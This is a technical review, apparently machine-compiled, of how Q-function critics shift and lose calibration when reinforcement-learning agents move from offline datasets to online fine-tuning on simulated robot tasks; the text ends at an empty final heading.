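# Recalibrating Q-functions when reinforcement learning moves from offline data to online interaction

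## What is a Q-function, and what changes when training moves from stored data to live interaction?

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from a numerical reward how to make a sequence of decisions. Usually it learns online, by acting, recording the outcome and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns from a fixed dataset of past decisions made by, for example, a human operator or an older agent. Offline-to-online fine-tuning begins with training on the dataset, where the agent's mistakes can't damage a robot, and continues with data that the agent collects itself.

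Most such methods carry two neural networks over from offline to online training: the policy, or actor, which chooses actions, and the Q-function, or critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action. The pretrained critic's values often shift as it adjusts to online data, and performance often falls around the same time. Recalibration is this shift in the critic's values.

### Rewards, returns and the Q-function

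At each step the agent is in a state $s$ (for a robot, its joint angles and velocities), takes an action $a$ (the torques on its motors), receives a reward $r$ and lands in a next state $s'$. One record $(s, a, r, s')$ is a transition. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so distant rewards count for less. The Q-function of a policy is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

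$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big]$$

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with three squares in a column and an exit at each end, where only the bottom exit gives a reward, which is 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a step down under the best policy is worth 1 from the lowest square, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the top. With $\gamma = 0$, only the step into the bottom exit has any value. With $\gamma = 1$, going up and going down from the middle square have the same value, since the agent can always turn round and collect the reward later.

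These numbers depend on the environment, the discount factor and the policy. No dataset appears in the definition.

### How the critic learns

The Q-function obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the policy does next:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\,\big], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

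Training turns this equation into a regression problem. For each stored transition the algorithm samples a next action $a'$ from the current policy and computes the Bellman target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a')$$

It then adjusts the critic's weights $\theta$ to reduce the temporal-difference (TD) loss

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[(Q_\theta(s,a) - y)^2\big]$$

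where $\mathcal{D}$ is the replay buffer, the store of transitions from which training batches come. The difference inside the square is the TD error.

The target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state, a practice called bootstrapping. In Murphy's column of squares, a table of values that starts at zero fills in backwards. The first episode gives the last step its value of 1, the second gives the step before it 0.9, and the third gives the step before that 0.81. If the critic is wrong about one state, the error spreads backwards in the same way to the states that lead there.

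TD learning converges under suitable conditions when the values are stored in a table. Murphy explains that it can diverge with neural networks because each update treats the target as a constant, even though the target depends on the weights being updated. The usual precaution is a target network, a second copy of the critic whose weights $\bar\theta$ slowly follow the critic's weights $\theta$: $\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\bar\theta + \eta\,\theta$ for some small $\eta$.

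*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the general actor-critic loop. The agent acts with its current policy for some steps and adds the transitions to the buffer. The algorithm then draws random batches from the buffer and updates the critic with several gradient steps on the TD loss. To update the actor, it takes states from the buffer, samples fresh actions from the policy, and raises the probability of actions that the critic scores above the policy's average. The loop then repeats. The actor therefore moves towards actions the critic scores highly, whether or not those scores are right.

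Soft actor-critic (SAC) is the standard online version of this loop in the fine-tuning literature. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, reward the policy for randomness as well as for success, which keeps it exploring. Their target is

$$y = r + \gamma\Big(\min_{i=1,2} Q_{\bar\theta_i}(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\Big)$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets how strongly SAC rewards randomness, and the algorithm tunes it automatically. An actor trained to seek high values tends to choose actions that a critic overestimates. Taking the minimum of two critics counters this bias because separately trained critics seldom make the same error. SAC needs five networks by the count in *SACn* (2025): an actor, two critics, and a target copy of each critic. Haarnoja and colleagues used SAC to teach a real four-legged robot to walk from scratch in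 about 160,000 steps, or two hours. Pretraining on old data is worthwhile only if it improves on this kind of training from scratch.

### Why a fixed dataset makes this harder

In principle, offline training uses the same loop but takes no actions in the environment. It fills the buffer with the dataset and runs the gradient steps. Levine and colleagues note that any algorithm that can reuse old data could be trained this way, but that many fail when they are.

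The TD loss fits the critic only at actions in the dataset, which come from the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, the policy or mixture of policies that produced the data. The target, however, evaluates the critic at $a'$, an action from the learned policy that the data may rarely contain in that state. The critic's output for such an out-of-distribution action is unreliable. Since the actor is trained to maximise the critic's output, it comes to favour actions whose values are overestimated, and bootstrapping spreads these errors to the values of earlier states.

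Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and measured it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, they trained two agents side by side with the same algorithm on the same stream of data, but only one of them acted in the environment. The passive agent performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the acting agent stayed stable. Even when the dataset came from an expert, the passive agent soon drifted to non-expert actions whose values it overestimated, and failed to learn.

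An agent that interacts with its environment can correct such errors by trying the overrated action. The reward is lower than expected, so the next update lowers the action's estimated value. An agent training offline can't try the action, so it never gets this feedback.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the critic encounters unfamiliar actions during offline training but no unfamiliar states, because every $s'$ in a target comes from the dataset. Unfamiliar states appear when the policy starts to act. Levine and colleagues illustrate the effect with a policy that imitates perfect examples and errs at a small rate. In the worst case, its mistakes grow with the square of the episode length if the training states come from someone else's behaviour, but only in proportion to the length if they come from its own.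 Online training therefore addresses a real problem, but it also takes the critic into states where its values have never been fitted to data.

### How offline methods keep the values in check

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) pushes the suspect values down. Kumar and colleagues add a penalty to the TD loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,L(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q_\theta(s,a) - \sum_a \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,Q_\theta(s,a)\Big]$$

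Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty, not SAC's temperature. The first sum is the critic's average value over the current policy's actions, and the second is its average over the dataset's actions (for continuous actions, the sums become integrals). The penalty lowers the values of actions that the current policy prefers and raises the values of actions in the data, so the two effects roughly cancel for an action that is common in both. This deliberate underestimation is called conservatism, or pessimism. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough $\alpha$, the critic's average value over the policy's actions does not exceed the true value in any dataset state. The guarantee covers only the average, not each action, and the values can still be far too low. This does limited harm offline, where the actor needs only the ranking of actions. Online, the scale of the values matters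 too, and *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a calibrated variant to address this. Researchers are also still working to reduce excess pessimism offline. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) does so with targets that span several steps of a recorded trajectory, which draws the critic closer to the behaviour policy's value.

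Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the question altogether: while training the critic it never evaluates an action outside the data. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, fit a separate state value $V(s)$ with a lopsided squared loss:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big], \qquad u = Q_{\bar\theta}(s,a) - V(s)$$

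At $\tau = 0.5$ this gives the average value of the dataset's actions in a state. As $\tau$ approaches 1, it approaches the value of the best of them. The critic then regresses on $r + \gamma V(s')$, and the policy imitates the dataset's actions, with more weight on those that beat $V(s)$. $V$ is fitted separately because applying the asymmetric loss directly to the Bellman target would also favour lucky transitions, where a mediocre action happened to end well. The policy has no influence on the critic, so it cannot feed the critic's errors back into the critic's targets. However, the losses do not constrain the values of actions outside the dataset, which matters if a different algorithm takes over the critic online.

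Behaviour-regularised methods work mainly on the policy, by holding it near the data. TD3 is an online actor-critic method much like SAC, with two critics but a deterministic policy. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed a single line of it, so that the actor maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2\big]$$

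The squared term is behaviour cloning, plain imitation of the data, hence the name TD3+BC. It protects the critic indirectly, since a policy near the data supplies next actions that the critic can judge. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to ReBRAC, which puts a second penalty, with its own coefficient, inside the critic's target:

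$$y = r + \gamma\big(Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a') - \beta_2\,(a' - \hat a')^2\big)$$

where $\hat a'$ is the next action in the dataset. They also added a third hidden layer to both networks and layer normalisation to the critic, which rescales the signals inside the network and which other work had linked to less wild extrapolation. A ReBRAC critic estimates the return minus all future penalties. Its values therefore carry a built-in discount wherever the policy departs from the data.

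### What the switch changes

During offline training, the state-action pairs in the TD loss follow the distribution $\rho_{\text{off}}(s,a) = d^{\pi_\beta}(s)\,\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$, where $d^{\pi_\beta}(s)$ is how often the behaviour policy visits a state. Once the agent acts for itself, its own transitions follow $\rho_{\pi}(s,a) = d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$. The updates then average over

$$\rho_m = m\,\rho_{\text{off}} + (1-m)\,\rho_{\pi}$$

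where $m$ is the share of offline data in each batch. Offline training is the case $m = 1$. Fine-tuning with $m = 0$ is the no-retention setting, in which the dataset plays no further part, and anything in between is retention. Nakamoto and colleagues, for example, fine-tune on a weighted mixture. (The formula idealises a little: a real buffer also holds transitions from slightly older versions of the policy.)

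The environment, reward, and discount factor stay the same when training moves online, so the true Q-function of any fixed policy does not change either. A critic that matched $Q^\pi$ at every state and action would have an expected TD error of zero for every value of $m$, and online data would not change it.

Pretrained critics change during fine-tuning for several reasons. They contain errors where the dataset was thin, and $\rho_\pi$ puts weight on those places. Many also contain deliberate biases, such as those from CQL's or ReBRAC's penalty. If the fine-tuning algorithm drops the penalty at the switch, the function that minimises the loss changes along with the data. And when the policy improves, $Q^\pi$ rises, so the critic's estimates should rise too. A jump in the average Q-value during fine-tuning can therefore come from correcting an old error, removing an intended bias, improving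 the policy or introducing a new error.

### The test domains

Most of the evidence comes from simulated robots with public datasets. Nearly every fine-tuning study uses the *D4RL* collection (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), which typically has a million steps per dataset and includes a simulator to test the result. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) uses the same files. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Four groups of tasks recur across these studies.

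- In AntMaze, a four-legged robot with eight joints crosses a maze and receives a reward of 1 only at the goal. The recorded trips mostly run between other points, so the agent has to join pieces of different trips, which Fu and colleagues call stitching. The "play" datasets use hand-picked start and goal points, the "diverse" ones random points.
- In Kitchen, a robot arm with nine joints completes four subtasks, such as opening a microwave. The "complete" dataset shows full solutions but has only 3,679 transitions, against 136,937 in "partial" and "mixed", by the count in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In "mixed" no single trajectory solves all four subtasks, as *Policy Agnostic RL* (2024) points out, so exploration has to supply the rest.
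- In Adroit, a five-fingered hand twirls a pen, opens a door, hammers a nail or moves a ball. People recorded just 25 demonstrations per task. The fine-tuning version in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) adds trajectories from an imitation policy and gives a reward only for success.
- The locomotion tasks (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d) reward the robot at every step. Their datasets come from policies of known quality, from random through half-trained ("medium") to mixtures with expert data.

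Tarasov and colleagues compared the offline methods on three of these groups, and their averages show roughly where fine-tuning starts:

| Method | Locomotion (18 datasets) | AntMaze (6) | Adroit (12) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD3+BC | 70.3 | 28.7 | 49.9 |
| IQL | 72.9 | 58.3 | 53.4 |
| CQL | 73.6 | 50.6 | 40.3 |
| ReBRAC | 81.2 | 76.8 | 58.6 |

The CQL row is the least comparable because its figures come from other papers, while Tarasov and colleagues tuned and ran the other three methods. Tarasov and colleagues regard locomotion scores as saturated, so those tasks are a weak test of fine-tuning. Adroit has more room for improvement than its averages suggest, because no method in the comparison averages above 26 when the expert datasets are excluded. Starting scores also vary a great deal between runs. On one of the large mazes, ReBRAC scored 60.4 with a standard deviation of 26.1 over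 ten random seeds. Fujimoto and Gu also found that the performance of offline policies varies widely between test episodes and between late checkpoints. A small dip after the switch to online training, in a handful of runs, may only reflect this variation.

Newer studies add two more suites, OGBench and Robomimic. OGBench has longer mazes and tasks in which a robot arm rearranges cubes, opens drawers and solves button puzzles. It is designed for agents that must reach any given goal, but fine-tuning studies generally use its versions with one fixed goal and an ordinary reward. Robomimic consists of human demonstrations in which a simulated robot arm lifts a block, drops a can into a bin or fits a square nut over a peg. The agent receives a reward only when it succeeds.

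## How can one tell whether a Q-function is well calibrated?

Researchers call a critic "calibrated" for different reasons, and a critic can be calibrated in one sense and badly off in another. Four properties need separating:

- Correct absolute value: $Q(s,a)$ equals the true expected return $Q^\pi(s,a)$. The gap $\Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value error.
- Correct scale: the values lie in the right range on average, even if individual ones are wrong.
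- Correct ranking: within each state, the critic orders the actions as $Q^\pi$ does.
- Consistency with its own targets: the TD error is small.

A Q-function can have the right scale and still rank actions wrongly. Suppose two actions in a state have true values of 10 and 8. A critic that assigns them 1 and 0.8 ranks them correctly, but at a tenth of the right scale. A critic that assigns them 8 and 10 has the right average and misses each value by only 2, but it leads the actor to choose the worse action. *RankQ* (2026) makes this objection to Cal-QL, which keeps the values of the policy's actions from falling below the value of a reference policy. This gives the critic a reasonable scale, but the critic still uniformly favours dataset actions over all others.

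### What the policy update depends on

A policy that always takes the highest-valued action depends only on the ranking. Most actors are softer than that. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, hold the policy near its pretrained version $\pi_{\text{off}}$ with a penalty of weight $\beta$, and give the ideal policy for this objective in closed form:

$$\pi^\star(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{off}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big)}{Z(s)}$$

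$Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If every value in a state rises by the same amount, the change cancels against $Z(s)$ and the policy stays the same. But multiplying the values by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten. With $\beta = 1$ and two actions that $\pi_{\text{off}}$ takes equally often, values of 10 and 8 give the better action a probability of 88%, while values of 1 and 0.8 give it 55%. SAC's temperature works the same way, so these actors depend on the gaps between the actions' values as well as on their order.

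The absolute level of the Q-values matters indirectly, because online updates do not change every action's value at once. Take the critic with the values 1 and 0.8 again. If the agent tries the worse action and gets a return of 8, the update raises that action's value far above 1 and reverses the ranking. The actor's update does not use the TD error directly, but the TD error is the easiest quantity to log.

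### A wrong value with zero TD error

A Q-function can have zero TD error and still be badly calibrated. For example, a transition might have zero reward and a discount of 0.9, with a next state-action pair that is missing from the data. The network might output 10 for that pair when its true value is 1. The target for the current pair is then $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If the critic fits this target exactly, the TD error is zero, but the true value is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$.

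Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, analyse this problem in general. They work with the Bellman error $\epsilon$, which is the expected TD error, and show that it is a difference of two value errors:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

Value errors of the same sign can cancel in the Bellman error. In the example, the errors are 8.1 and 9, so the Bellman error is $8.1 - 0.9 \times 9 = 0$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a critic that is too high by 1 everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01. If its errors were instead randomly $+1$ or $-1$, the critic would be just as inaccurate, but its expected absolute Bellman error would be 1.

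Even with complete data, the Bellman error only loosely bounds the value error. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the average absolute Bellman error is $C$ over the state-action pairs the policy visits, the average absolute value error lies between $C/(1+\gamma)$ and $C/(1-\gamma)$. For $C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the average value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. If the data lack a transition that the policy would reach, the value error has no upper limit.

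They also tested the point on five simulated robots, using datasets from increasingly noisy versions of an expert policy. Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) reduces the Bellman error directly, adjusting the value and its target together. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) holds the target fixed during each update, as the critics in this field do. The results on HalfCheetah are typical:

| Training data | BRM: Bellman error | BRM: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error |
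| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert's own actions | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| Noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| Noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

Bellman error is measured here as a mean square, and value error as a fraction of the average true value. At a noise level of 0.5, Bellman residual minimization (BRM) reached its lowest Bellman error and its highest value error. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) estimated values more accurately than BRM on every noisy dataset for all five robots, even though its Bellman error was often hundreds of times larger.

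TD error still has some use. Fujimoto and colleagues found that Bellman error correlated strongly with value error when they compared critics from the same algorithm on data from the policy under evaluation. Tracking one run's TD error on fresh rollouts is therefore more informative than comparing the losses of a CQL critic and an IQL critic.

### What one can measure at the switch

The true Q-function is unknown at the start of online training, but several checks can partially test calibration. Below, a "held batch" is a fixed sample from the offline dataset or the online buffer, used only for measurement.

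| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted value against observed return | Bias on the actions the policy takes | Actions the policy does not take |
| Average Q on held batches | A sudden change of level | Whether the change is a correction or a new error |
| TD error on held batches | Loss of fit to one of the two distributions | Errors that a value shares with its target |
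| Divergence between old and new critics | How far the critic's preferences have moved | Whether the old preferences were right |
| Disagreement between twin critics | Actions far from the data | Errors that both critics share |

The most direct check is to compare a Q-function's predictions with observed returns. In *A Perspective of Q-value Estimation on Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran pretrained locomotion policies, computed the relative gap between predicted and observed returns, and subtracted the same gap for an online SAC agent. By this measure, CQL and TD3+BC usually overestimated, despite their pessimism, while EDAC, an offline method built on a critic ensemble, underestimated. Nakamoto and colleagues report the opposite for CQL on one task, where its values were far too small until fine-tuning corrected them. CQL's guarantee is loose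 enough to allow both errors, so one can't infer the direction of the error from the choice of algorithm alone.

An ordinary rollout tests only the actions that the policy chooses. To test others, *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) uses a simulator to force a chosen first action and then lets the policy continue. The experiment blended each of 128 dataset actions with a random action at six strengths and averaged 64 rollouts per blend. This required 49,152 rollouts per critic, more than a real robot could perform. Disagreement between twin critics takes almost no computation to measure by comparison, and in this experiment it rose with the true error, at a rank correlation of 0.943. However, that correlation is based on only six averages from a single puzzle task. It shows that the critics disagree more as actions become more random, but not that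 disagreement can identify which individual values are wrong.

*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) uses a version that needs less computation, with three rollouts from each of 1,000 stored state-action pairs. As a control, it adds a second critic trained from scratch on independent data. The training critic overestimated, but the independent critic did not show the same bias, although its squared error also grew as the policy moved away from the behaviour policy. This suggests that the actor exploiting its own critic is a source of overestimation separate from ordinary inaccuracy.

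Ranking is harder to check. Zhang and colleagues compared predicted and true values using Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how well two orderings agree. The offline critics scored clearly below SAC. But the values came from successive moments of an episode, so the comparison mostly tests whether the critic gives better states higher values. A critic whose output didn't depend on the action could still score well. The actor depends on how the critic ranks different actions in the same state, which a test of preference accuracy measures directly.

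For average Q and TD error, the choice of batch matters as much as the measurement. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* tracks both quantities on offline and online data, and finds that in some runs the TD error grows on offline data while staying small on online data. The training loss alone would not have shown this. TD error can also rise when the critic improves. In the zero-error example, suppose the agent reaches the missing pair and corrects its value from 10 to 1. The target for the earlier pair falls to 0.9 while its value is still 9, so its TD error rises from 0 to 8.1.

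Average Q has the same ambiguity. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, show that a new critic's average value climbs quickly on a cube-stacking task while a reused critic's stays low. Since the policy changes too, one can't tell from the curves alone which critic is more accurate. To measure accuracy, they built a grid of 16 states where they could compute the exact Q-function, and the new critic had the lower error. But they had deliberately built a mismatch between offline and true values into the grid, so the result shows that a reused critic can stay biased, but not how often this happens.

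The usual way to compare old and new critics is to convert each one's values for a few sampled actions into probabilities with a softmax, then compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ. Adding the same constant to every value doesn't change the softmax, so the divergence is zero if every value in a state falls by 50. The divergence therefore can't detect this kind of shift, which does show up in average Q.

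None of these critic-based measurements has yet proved a reliable warning of collapse. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned CQL agents without offline data on four tasks and tracked three measures over the first 30,000 steps. They recorded how often the current critic assigned a higher value to the new policy's action when the critic from the end of training assigned a higher value to the pretrained policy's action, how large these mismatches were, and how much the values changed per update. No measure consistently matched the drops in performance. Penalising the KL divergence between old and new critics slowed the critic's shift, but performance still collapsed. The evidence is limited because the study used three seeds and because the end-of-training critic, which served as the reference, was itself learned alongside a different policy. Cho and colleagues do not rule out critic error as a cause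 of the collapse.

### Bellman calibration

van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, borrow a weaker standard from forecasting. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. By analogy, a value function $v$ is Bellman calibrated for a policy $\pi$ if, among all states with the same predicted value, the average Bellman target equals that value:

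$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r + \gamma\, v(s') \;\big|\; v(s)\,\big]$$

A value function $v$ is calibrated if, within each group of states that it assigns the same value, that value equals the average of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so $v(s) = \mathbb{E}[r + \gamma v(s') \mid v(s)]$. This is weaker than the Bellman equation, which must hold in every state separately, because errors can cancel within a group. The true value function is therefore always calibrated, but so are some useless ones. If the average reward is 0.1 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, a function that outputs 1 everywhere is calibrated, since $0.1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1$. The calibration error $\text{Cal}(v)$ is the root-mean-square gap between the two sides of the calibration equation.

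The correction procedure leaves the trained network alone and fits a one-dimensional map on top of its output:

1. Sort the states in a fresh sample into bins by their original predicted value.
2. Compute each state's Bellman target from the current corrected values.
3. Replace the value of each bin with the average target in that bin.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the bins unchanged.

If the data come from another policy, the targets need reweighting. Van der Laan and Kallus use a form that is correct if either the weights or a model of the targets is correct. They apply the same procedure to critics, using state-action pairs. In practice, they recommend choosing the bins with a monotone regression.

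With $B$ bins and $n$ transitions, the calibration error after $K$ rounds satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{Cal}(V_K) \le c\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{B}{n}\log\tfrac{n}{B}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right) + \text{(target error)} + \text{(iteration error)}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The bound does not depend on the number of state dimensions, and it does not require that the network could represent the true value function. Accuracy is another matter. The value error also includes whatever the original prediction failed to distinguish: if two states share a predicted value but differ in true value, no map can separate them. The value-error bound also contains a factor that grows when the policy visits states the sample rarely covers. In the zero-TD-error example this factor is infinite, so the bound gives no protection there.

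In a simulation where the reward changed from $r$ to $2 + 1.5r$, recalibrating an old value function on 100 new samples cut its squared error by 37%. This case is favourable because a straight line can undo the change. On Hopper, with critics for eleven target policies, the recommended procedure lowered the calibration error by 21%, but the squared Bellman error did not improve and the error in the estimated policy return fell by only 2%. Bellman calibration with a monotone map corrects the scale of the values but cannot reverse the order of two actions, so an actor that ranks actions wrongly will gain little from it.

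### From a fixed policy to a changing one

All of these guarantees concern one fixed target policy. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to the weights that correct for differences in how often two policies visit each state, again for a given policy. In fine-tuning, the closest match to this fixed-policy setting is rollout warm-up, when the agent collects data with the frozen pretrained policy. Those data come from the target policy, so they need no reweighting, and they were not used to pretrain the critic. However, the theorems assume independent transitions, and successive steps of an episode are correlated.

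Once the actor starts to update, a calibrated critic can become miscalibrated without any change in its own weights, because $Q^\pi$ has moved. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$, the error splits into two parts:

$$|Q - Q^{\pi'}| \le |Q - Q^{\pi}| + |Q^{\pi} - Q^{\pi'}|$$

Cho and colleagues prove a lemma that bounds how much the average of $|Q - Q^{\pi}|$ can change when the agent visits different states and actions. The change is at most $2Q_{\max}$ times the distance between the two visit distributions, where $Q_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. If the KL divergence between the policies is at most $\delta$, this bound is of order $\sqrt{\delta}$, provided that small changes in the policy cause only small changes in where the agent goes. A walking robot that is close to falling may well violate that condition. The lemma also leaves out $|Q^{\pi} - Q^{\pi'}|$, the change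 in the true values, which is large when fine-tuning works. One could recalibrate with new data after every actor update, but van der Laan and Kallus prove nothing about such a loop and explicitly distinguish their correction from fine-tuning.

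## What happens to values and performance when online training begins?

When online training begins, the data change first. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, measured this change with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its training examples and can then estimate how likely a new example would be among them. They trained it on halfcheetah-random, a dataset of random movements by a simulated two-legged runner, then trained a CQL agent on the same dataset and let it act. The state-action pairs the agent collected had clearly different likelihoods from those in the dataset. This is a favourable case for finding a gap, because CQL can learn to run from random movements, and a running robot reaches states that a randomly moving one rarely does. A good offline policy can therefore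 cause a larger shift than a poor one. Narrow datasets, such as those from a single policy, also make it easy for the agent to reach state-action pairs that the data don't cover.

Lee and colleagues pretrained a CQL agent on halfcheetah-medium and fine-tuned it with SAC. When the batches contained only online data, the average return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000. When they put the offline and online data in one buffer and sampled uniformly, training was stable at first, but the agent improved slowly and its final performance suffered. If the buffer starts with a million offline transitions, online data make up less than 5% of it after 50,000 steps, so uniform sampling gives them very little weight. Both agents dropped CQL's penalty at the switch to online training, so the missing penalty can't explain the difference between them.

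Another experiment paired one pretrained policy with two critics, CQL's pessimistic critic and a critic from fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which is not pessimistic. On halfcheetah-random, both pairs fine-tuned about equally well. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, whose data comes from more skilled and selective policies, the pair with the FQE critic lost its initial skill, and its average return fell to zero at one point. Both pairs started with the same policy, so the critic caused the difference.

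### The jump in CQL's values

Nakamoto and colleagues tracked values and performance together. In their diagnostic task, a robot arm uses camera images to pick up and place an object while a second object is in view as a distraction. It receives a reward only for success. They compared CQL, IQL, TD3+BC and advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC), which keeps the policy close to recorded actions both offline and online. All four started fine-tuning at a normalised return of about 0.5. IQL, TD3+BC and AWAC then improved slowly. CQL lost much of its initial performance and needed a great deal of online interaction to recover before it could improve further.

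The starting scores were equal, so they did not predict this difference. Nakamoto and colleagues also point to earlier comparisons in which the stronger offline methods tended to fine-tune worse, even on the same task.

In an experiment with CQL, the average Q-value over the dataset stayed far below the true return during offline training. When fine-tuning began at 50,000 steps, the average jumped towards the true range and the success rate fell. The success rate recovered while the Q-values adjusted. Once the Q-values roughly matched the range of true returns, the agent improved normally.

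The two changes happen at the same time, but that doesn't establish which drives the other, because a recovering policy also raises the true values. The plot does show that a large shift in the values is not in itself a sign of damage, since the values were moving towards the true ones while the policy was at its worst. Keeping the offline dataset in the training batches did not prevent the drop in performance in these runs.

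### What happens without the offline dataset

The drop is more severe when fine-tuning doesn't use the offline dataset. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned CQL, IQL and Cal-QL agents on kitchen-partial, a robot-arm task with four subtasks. With offline data in the batches, all three methods worked as intended. Without it, CQL and IQL immediately fell to a success rate of nearly 0% and never recovered. Cal-QL also fell, then recovered, but hardly improved on its pretrained performance. IQL has no penalty that pushes values down, so the collapse is not confined to methods that have one, like CQL.

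Cho and colleagues repeated the comparison for CQL on four tasks with five seeds each. Removing the offline data caused a sharp early drop in performance on three of them. The exception was door-binary, the Adroit door-opening task, where the pretrained policy rarely succeeded, so its performance could not fall much.

Zhou and colleagues then varied the amount of offline data. They fine-tuned Cal-QL on kitchen-partial with 0, 5, 10 or 25% offline data in each batch, and evaluated the critic separately on the two kinds of data:

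| Measurement | As the offline share shrinks |
| --- | --- |
| Success rate | Falls further |
| Average Q-value on offline data | Moves further from its starting level |
| TD error on offline data | Grows substantially |
| TD error on online data | Stays small at every share |

The critic fitted the new data at every share but lost its fit to the old data. CQL, IQL and Cal-QL showed the same pattern, which was mildest in Cal-QL.

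A poor fit to the offline data doesn't always matter. The AntMaze datasets, for example, cover nearly the whole maze, but fine-tuning has a single goal, so an agent can lose accuracy in corridors it will never use again without performing worse. On kitchen-partial, the success rate fell along with the fit, so the loss of fit is more likely to have mattered there.

### The values can move in either direction

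The runs without offline data also differ from Nakamoto and colleagues' run in that the values fell. Zhou and colleagues plotted the average Q-value on online data for CQL on kitchen-mixed, Cal-QL on kitchen-complete and IQL on kitchen-partial. In all three, it dropped when fine-tuning began at 500,000 steps and rose again only after the policy had lost performance. They call the fall a "downward spiral", and their explanation involves the critic's low estimates in unfamiliar places.

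This fall isn't directly comparable with the earlier jump. Nakamoto and colleagues averaged Q-values over the offline dataset and kept training on it, while Zhou and colleagues averaged them over online data and trained only on that data. The tasks also differed. Still, both a sudden rise and a sudden fall have accompanied a loss of performance, so the direction of the shift is a poor warning sign.

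*OGPO* (2026), which introduces a method for fine-tuning generative robot policies, calls the early dip in performance "pervasive" and reports a less regular pattern in the critic's errors. It compares the critic's lowest, average and highest predictions with the returns that followed in 32 episodes, run from checkpoints early, midway and late in training. The predictions swung widely between overestimates and underestimates. Such errors could cancel out in an average Q-value and go unnoticed.

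### Unlearning and forgetting

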